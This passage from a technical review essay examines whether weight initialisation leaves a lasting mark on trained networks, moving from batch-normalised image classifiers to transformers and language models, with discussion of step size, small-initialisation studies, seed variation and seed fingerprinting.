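Most of the measured lasting effect of initialisation therefore seems to come from its influence on step size. A network that starts with large weights takes steps that are too small, and plain SGD can't correct this.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018), Arora, Li and Lyu proved that the gradient of a scale-invariant weight vector is always perpendicular to the vector, so every SGD step makes the vector longer. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient has length 1 when the vector has length 1. At length 0.1, the gradient has length 10 and the vector grows to 0.14 in one step, which halves its effective learning rate. At length 2.5, the gradient has length 0.4 and the vector grows by only about 0.000003. So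 plain SGD can lower an effective learning rate that is too high but can't raise one that is too low, which would explain why 5,000 epochs did not help. In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), weight norms did grow steadily in networks trained on small photographs without weight decay.

Weight decay can shorten the vectors again, which raises the effective learning rate, as *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (2019) explains. Without gradient updates, a weight-decay clock of T would shrink the weights by a factor of e^T. Shrinking them 25-fold, from the largest initial scale to the smallest, would take a clock of about 3.2. This lies between 0.94, where Das and colleagues found a large spread, and 4.7, where they found a very small one.

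Adam depends less on the initial scale because it divides out the size of the gradient. In a layer with a fan-in of 1,152, weights initialised at σ_w = 2.5 have a standard deviation of 0.074. Adam can move each weight by about 0.001 per step, so about 74 steps in one direction are enough to move a weight as far as its typical initial value.

### How a small step size leads to a worse solution

The networks in the main SGD experiment generalised worse despite fitting the training data almost perfectly, so the lower effective learning rate did not simply slow training down. Similarly, Arora and colleagues proved that, with smooth activation functions, gradient descent approaches a point with zero gradient at any fixed learning rate for the scale-invariant weights, but they still had to tune the rate to get the best test accuracy. Normalisation thus makes trainability less sensitive to the scale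 of the weights, but generalisation can still depend on it.

In *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022) trained batch-normalised image classifiers from the same random weights with the same order of batches. They froze the last layer and rescaled the other weights to a fixed total length after each step, so that only the effective learning rate differed between runs.

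At low learning rates, training converged. At intermediate rates, the loss hovered well above zero, and at the highest rates the network did no better than guessing. Among the runs that converged, higher rates gave lower test error and flatter minima, where the loss rises more slowly around the solution. This held even among networks with the same training loss, so the slower runs weren't worse just because they had made less progress. The solutions also lay in separate valleys of the loss, and a straight line from one to another crossed a region of high loss.

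When Kodryan and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through a convergent run, the network stayed in the same valley of the loss surface. When they raised it enough, the network left and settled in a flatter valley. The learning rate early in training can therefore determine which solution the network reaches, even if the initial function stays the same.

Das and colleagues acknowledge the role of scale invariance in an appendix. They consider σ_w a useful tracer because normalisation partly removes its effect on the network's output, while the optimiser still responds to it. They caution that their clocks come from linear and scale-invariant models and are not proven for ResNets. Their experiments cover only normalised ResNets on CIFAR-10, with one scale for all layers. They tried layer normalisation, but it also cancels a change in the scale of a whole weight matrix.

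They conclude that regularisation during training matters more in practice than the preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues found in untrained networks. The results with the standard recipe show that σ_w can stop mattering. But σ_w hardly changes the function prior of a normalised network, so the experiment can't show whether training erases that prior. All the runs may have started with much the same preference for simple functions and kept it. A better test would apply the standard recipe to networks without normalisation, such as Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks, where σ_w changes the prior.

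### When the starting function itself is bad

Changing the starting function avoids part of this problem. Liu and colleagues did this by first training ResNet18 on random labels. They made several copies of each CIFAR-10 image, blanked out a random 10% of the pixels in each copy and gave each copy its own random label. They then trained the network on the correct labels. With plain SGD, it fitted these labels perfectly, but it generalised worse when the first stage had used more copies. When they added crops and flips, an L2 penalty and momentum, the number of copies made no difference.

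Each part of the recipe removed most of the damage by itself. With only an L2 penalty, test accuracy was 87.4% from an ordinary start and 83.2% from the bad start. With only momentum, the figures were 89.2% and 89.0% respectively. Liu and colleagues argue that regularisation makes good solutions easier to find because it changes the path of training long before the fit is perfect, rather than only choosing between networks that already fit the data.

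Step size may have contributed here too, since ResNet18 also uses batch normalisation. Training on random labels without weight decay increases the norm of the scale-invariant weights, which lowers the effective learning rate in the second round of training. Momentum of 0.9, the value Liu and colleagues used, makes a series of steps in the same direction up to ten times larger.

Their distance measurements show how much the full recipe changes the scale of the weights. From the bad start, the distance between the starting and final weights was 12.4 times the size of the final weights, so the starting weights must have been at least 11.4 times as large as the final ones. For scale-invariant weights, shrinking by that much raises the effective learning rate at least 130-fold, although the schedule also cut the learning rate itself by a factor of 100.

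Removing the effect of initialisation doesn't guarantee the best solution. With momentum alone, the two initialisations reached accuracies within 0.2 points of each other, but both remained about six points below the 95.3% reached with the full recipe. In Das and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy with Adam also depended little on σ_w but stayed well below the 94.2% reached with the standard SGD recipe.

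## Does initialisation leave a lasting mark on language models?

Mingard and colleagues could compare small networks that fitted every training label, but language models read most of their text only once and rarely fit it perfectly. A lower loss could therefore mean either faster learning or a better inductive bias.

One way to separate these explanations is to look for models that have the same loss but behave differently. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that once loss had almost stopped falling, models with the same architecture and loss did better on other tasks if they had been trained for longer. The paper varied training rather than the initial weights, but the same test would work for initialisation. Another option is to train transformers on an artificial task they can fit almost perfectly, then test them on a question whose answer the training data leave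 open.

### Composing rules or memorising pairs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed a task of this kind in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*. Each input contains a number x followed by two symbols, with irrelevant numbers around them. Symbol 1 adds 5, symbol 2 adds 1, symbol 3 subtracts 2 and symbol 4 subtracts 8, so x followed by symbols 1 and 2 gives x + 6.

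The four symbols form 16 ordered pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on 14 of them with correct answers, and on (3, 4) with a deliberately wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10. They left out (4, 3). The training data are consistent with two answers for the missing pair. A model that applies each symbol's rule in turn would answer x − 10, while one that treats a pair and its reverse as the same would answer x − 6.

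They drew the initial weights with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is a layer's number of inputs. Setting γ to 0.5 gives LeCun's rule, and a larger γ gives smaller weights. Models with small initial weights tended to answer x − 10, while models with larger ones tended to answer x − 6. Deep models with the largest initial weights did badly even on new numbers followed by pairs they had seen.

For each setting, Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.0003 and three random seeds, so the result doesn't depend on a single rate, although the range is narrow. Within limits, a higher learning rate and stronger weight decay also made the model more likely to compose the rules.

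Models that answered x − 6 merged the two symbols in the first attention layer, before the number came in, which gave (3, 4) and (4, 3) nearly the same representation. Models that answered x − 10 first combined the number with each symbol separately. Composing requires four rules and one exception, while treating reversed pairs as equal requires ten rules. Zhang and colleagues think small weights favour composing because they make neurons condense into a few groups, so the network starts out simple.

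They also tested a GPT-2 model on COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical form. The model exceeded 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence under two training setups, but it did clearly better on unfamiliar combinations under the one with smaller initial weights. This is consistent with a difference in bias, but that setup also had stronger weight decay, so the initial weights may not explain all of the improvement. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) reports lower losses and better reasoning in language models from adjusting both initial weight size and weight decay, which leaves the same ambiguity.

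### Why some tasks come first

In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) mixed two tasks in one training set. In the reasoning task, the symbols were numbers from 11 to 20, and the answer was the sum of two symbols and another number. In the memory task, the symbols were numbers from 1 to 10, and each combination had a random answer.

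With γ = 0.3, a small transformer fitted the sums and the random answers at nearly the same speed. Its loss on unseen pairs of reasoning symbols hardly changed, so it had apparently memorised the sums too. With γ = 0.8, it learned the sums, including those for unseen pairs, much sooner than the random answers.

The first gradients explain this. A model with tiny weights initially gives every answer the same probability, so the gradient for a symbol's vector depends only on which answers accompany that symbol in the training data, and how often. Every memory symbol has the same distribution of random answers, so the vectors of these symbols move in the same direction and the model can't tell them apart. The vectors of reasoning symbols soon separate because their answers are distributed differently. For example, the answers that accompany symbol 20 are on average 9 higher than those for symbol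 11.

Through this mechanism, small weights seem to favour tasks in which each token alone carries some information about the answer, rather than reasoning as such. Yao and colleagues also drew random answers from a range that depended on the symbols. The model learned these much faster than ordinary random answers, although there was still no rule to find.

Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text. They trained a GPT-2 model on a mixture of simple children's stories and PrOntoQA, a dataset of artificial logic questions with worked steps. The loss fell much faster on the logic questions. Early in training, the average cosine similarity between token vectors was 0.12 for the logic questions and 0.53 for the stories. These results concern the order of learning, and a model could still learn both equally well in the end.

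### Small initial weights in ordinary pretraining

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, tested the idea on larger models. They trained transformers with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters for one pass over 36 billion tokens of web pages, Wikipedia articles, code and mathematics. They compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 1. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.022 to 0.0005, a factor of 45.

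The smaller weights lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in the 0.1-billion-parameter model but by only 0.003 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models of 58 and 134 million parameters from three seeds each and found standard deviations of up to 0.016 in the final loss, so a gain of 0.003 could easily be chance.

Hang and colleagues traced the shrinking gain to two parts of the architecture. The first is a small constant ε in RMSNorm, which divides a vector by

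√(mean square + ε).

The normalisation constant ε prevents division by zero and is commonly set to 10⁻⁵. At width 2,048, token vectors start with a mean square of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ when γ = 0.5 but only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ when γ = 1. With γ = 1, ε is much larger than the mean square it is added to, so the normalised vector has only about 15% of its intended size. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹² fixes this.

The second is the attention sink, language models' tendency to give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the first token's average share was about 0.11 higher with γ = 1. Hang and colleagues added gated attention, which multiplies each attention head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. A head with nothing useful to add can then reduce its output without attending to the first token.

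The table gives the approximate reduction in the largest model's loss from each change. The smaller ε was already in place when the gates were added.

| Change | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Adding gated attention | 0.004 | 0.047 |

Together with the original 0.003, these figures imply that γ = 1 was ahead by about 0.08 after both changes. Hang and colleagues estimate that this lead is equivalent to making the model 79% larger. They found the same pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

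They then compared the two modified 1.5-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Subject | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | science questions | 27.28 | 29.01 |
| TriviaQA | factual recall | 8.80 | 13.00 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 25.32 | 27.11 |
| HellaSwag | everyday situations | 38.74 | 43.38 |
| BBH | difficult reasoning | 28.18 | 29.50 |
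| SocialIQA | social situations | 40.17 | 40.22 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 2.70 | 7.60 |
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 6.00 | 10.00 |

The paper reports that the average rose from 22.47 to 24.98, although the eight scores listed for γ = 0.5 average 22.15. Every score improved, but several remained low. Guessing among the four options on MMLU gives 25%. On MATH500, the number of correct answers rose from 30 to 50.

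### Why the best value was γ = 1

Making the weights even smaller raised the loss again. Hang and colleagues explain this by comparing what the residual branches add with the token vector that enters the first layer. Normalisation gives each branch an input of length about √d, whatever the initial scale. Each of the branch's two weight matrices then multiplies the length by about d^(1/2−γ), so the output has length d^(3/2−2γ). The token vector has length d^(1/2−γ). Dividing one by the other gives

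d^(1−γ).

At width 2,048, ignoring factors that don't depend on width, the branches start about 45 times as large as the token vector when γ = 0.5, the same size when γ = 1, and about 1/45 as large when γ = 1.5. With γ = 1.5, the network starts close to the identity function and is slow to begin transforming its input. Measured ratios followed the formula.

The smaller weights also changed the course of training. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It roughly counts how many directions the matrix uses, regardless of the matrix's overall scale. Stable rank started high under both settings. With γ = 1 it dropped steeply early in training and then rose, as rows of the weight matrices first lined up in a few directions and later spread out. With γ = 0.5 it declined slowly throughout. Hang and colleagues argue that the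 drop and rise seen with γ = 1 lead the model to fit simple explanations before complicated ones, which should favour learning rules over memorising examples.

### A better bias or better optimisation?

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Hang and colleagues list one peak learning rate for each model size and report no separate tuning for each γ. In the largest model the peak rate was 0.0002, so their optimiser, AdamW, could move each weight by about 0.0002 per step at the peak. At that rate, moving a weight as far as its typical initial value takes about 110 steps in the same direction when γ = 0.5, but only two or three when γ = 1. This may partly explain the early drop in stable rank, since the first updates soon outweigh such small random weights.

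The learning rate may also have been too low for the standard model. *Depth Memory* (2026) tuned the rate for transformers of the same size and selected 0.001, five times as high, though it trained on different data and more of it. For its standard 400-million-parameter model, doubling the rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the loss by 0.019, a substantial fraction of the differences that Hang and colleagues attribute to initialisation. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that step size relative to weight size largely determines the loss curve. Where its theory predicts that curves should coincide, they differed less than the curves of repeated runs with different seeds.

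The balance argument for γ = 1 also fits the trainability account. Much like the argument for SkipInit, it concerns how strongly the branches contribute before training, and it requires no assumption about which functions the model tends to learn.

Hang and colleagues' strongest evidence for a bias is a comparison of the two models on 4 billion validation tokens. Most predictions changed little or became slightly worse, but a minority improved a lot. The largest gains were on tokens of moderate to high difficulty, including steps in a mathematical derivation that follow from earlier text.

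However, a model that had simply learned more might show the same pattern. Easy tokens leave little room for improvement, and the hardest are often unpredictable fragments. The measure also favours the middle of the range, because it divides the change in probability by the average of the two probabilities. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 scores 0.4, while a token already at 0.95 can score at most about 0.05.

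The benchmarks don't isolate reasoning either. Scores on TriviaQA, which mainly tests remembered facts, rose by 4.2 points, slightly more than on competition mathematics and far more than on BBH. A general improvement in training would explain this at least as well as a preference for rules over memorisation would.

The comparison also needs models with equal losses. Hang and colleagues could take the γ = 1 checkpoint whose loss matched the final loss of the γ = 0.5 model, then test both on mathematics and factual recall. If the γ = 1 checkpoint were still better at mathematics and no better at recall, it would have a different bias from the γ = 0.5 model. A sweep of learning rates for each γ would show how much of the γ = 1 model's lower final loss remains when both models train well.

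A smaller study suggests the advantage depends on the recipe. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model from seven kinds of initial weights, with one seed and one learning rate. Raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.02 to 0.08 increased the validation perplexity (e raised to the loss) from 21.68 to 22.20, a difference of only 0.024 in the loss.

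One of their results hints that models with similar loss can behave differently. A model whose initial weights varied in size across layers reached a perplexity of 22.06 and scored 76.2% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. The model whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.08 had a slightly worse perplexity but scored 80.9%. With only one seed, this difference could be due to chance.

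The artificial tasks therefore give good evidence of a lasting bias, because models that fit the same examples differ in how they answer a question those examples leave open. In ordinary pretraining, Hang and colleagues found that small weights can help, but better optimisation could explain most or all of the gain.

### Models that differ only in their seed

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random draws. Two models with the same initialisation rule but different seeds start from different weights. Comparing them shows whether the particular weights drawn have a lasting effect, which is a separate question from whether the scale of the initial weights does.

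van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two of the 410-million-parameter runs, which had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with lower scores. In those two runs the seed affected trainability.

The models agreed less about individual questions. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.5 between seeds at the end of training. On a test with four options per question, two models that choose each option equally often would then give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Models with the same overall ability can therefore get different questions right.

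Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds from this collection to track the disagreement during training. They measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. For the first 16 steps, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token. By step 256 the models were more alike because they had learned how common each token is but not yet how to use context. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

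The loss fell throughout, so models can approach the true distribution of text while moving away from one another. Predictions for common words and function words such as "the" ended up similar across seeds. Predictions for rare tokens ended up further apart than they had been before training.

These differences can't all come from the initial weights, because changing the seed in *PolyPythias* also changed how the training text was shuffled and grouped. They also vary from one draw of the weights to the next, whereas an inductive bias in the sense used so far would push most draws from one distribution towards the same kind of function.

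### Can a trained model reveal its seed?

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order. They first showed that untrained models predict some tokens more often than others. They gave random sequences of 1,024 tokens to an untrained GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With one seed, the same token was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences. With another seed, a different token was the top prediction for 6.35%. In a small LLaMA-type model, the most common top prediction appeared in less than 0.1% of cases, so the strength of the effect depends on the architecture.

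This resembles the initial guessing bias of image classifiers. Asymmetric activation functions such as ReLU make unrelated inputs more alike, and attention then strengthens the effect by averaging over tokens. After one ReLU layer and an average over T tokens, the correlation between two unrelated sequences is

T / (T + π − 1),

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens, compared with 0.32 without the averaging. The final vectors for all sequences therefore point in nearly the same direction, and the random weights determine which tokens that direction favours.

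Li and colleagues developed a test called SeedPrint to look for a trace of initialisation after training. It feeds the same random inputs to two models and finds the units in the last hidden layer that are unusually active in both. It then checks whether the activations of these units rise and fall together across inputs more than they would in unrelated models.

Researchers trained four 12-layer models on the same set of about 10 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. A statistical test matched each trained model to its own untrained version, with p-values below 0.01. None of the four comparisons with a different seed gave a significant match. The correlations were weak, and the test detects them by combining many units and inputs.

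SeedPrint also linked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to versions that others had trained further, including one trained on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code. But the comparison was with the finished Llama 2, not its random starting weights. It therefore shows how long traces of a trained model last, and traces of the starting weights may fade much sooner.

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found that models trained on identical data can be told apart by the text they write, even when they differ only in their seeds.

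A detectable trace of initialisation doesn't imply a difference in ability. Three of Garbers and Oh's initialisation schemes imitated the way weight sizes vary across the layers of trained models, and two of these also copied the spread of singular values. Some of the imposed pattern was still visible in the weights after 90,000 training steps, but none of the three models had a lower validation perplexity than the one with standard initial weights.

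Li and colleagues link one learned behaviour, the attention sink, to the structure of an untrained transformer. Because attention starts out as a plain average over the tokens so far, the variance of its output at position i is about 1/i of the first token's. They equalised the variances by multiplying each output by √(i/T), where T is the maximum sequence length, and kept this factor throughout training. The attention sink almost disappeared, but the model predicted text about as well as before, with perplexity changing from 21.33 to 21.02 on one set of texts and from 30.36 to 30.48 on another. Because the factor stayed in place during training, the experiment tests a change of architecture and can't show that the initial imbalance alone produces the sink.
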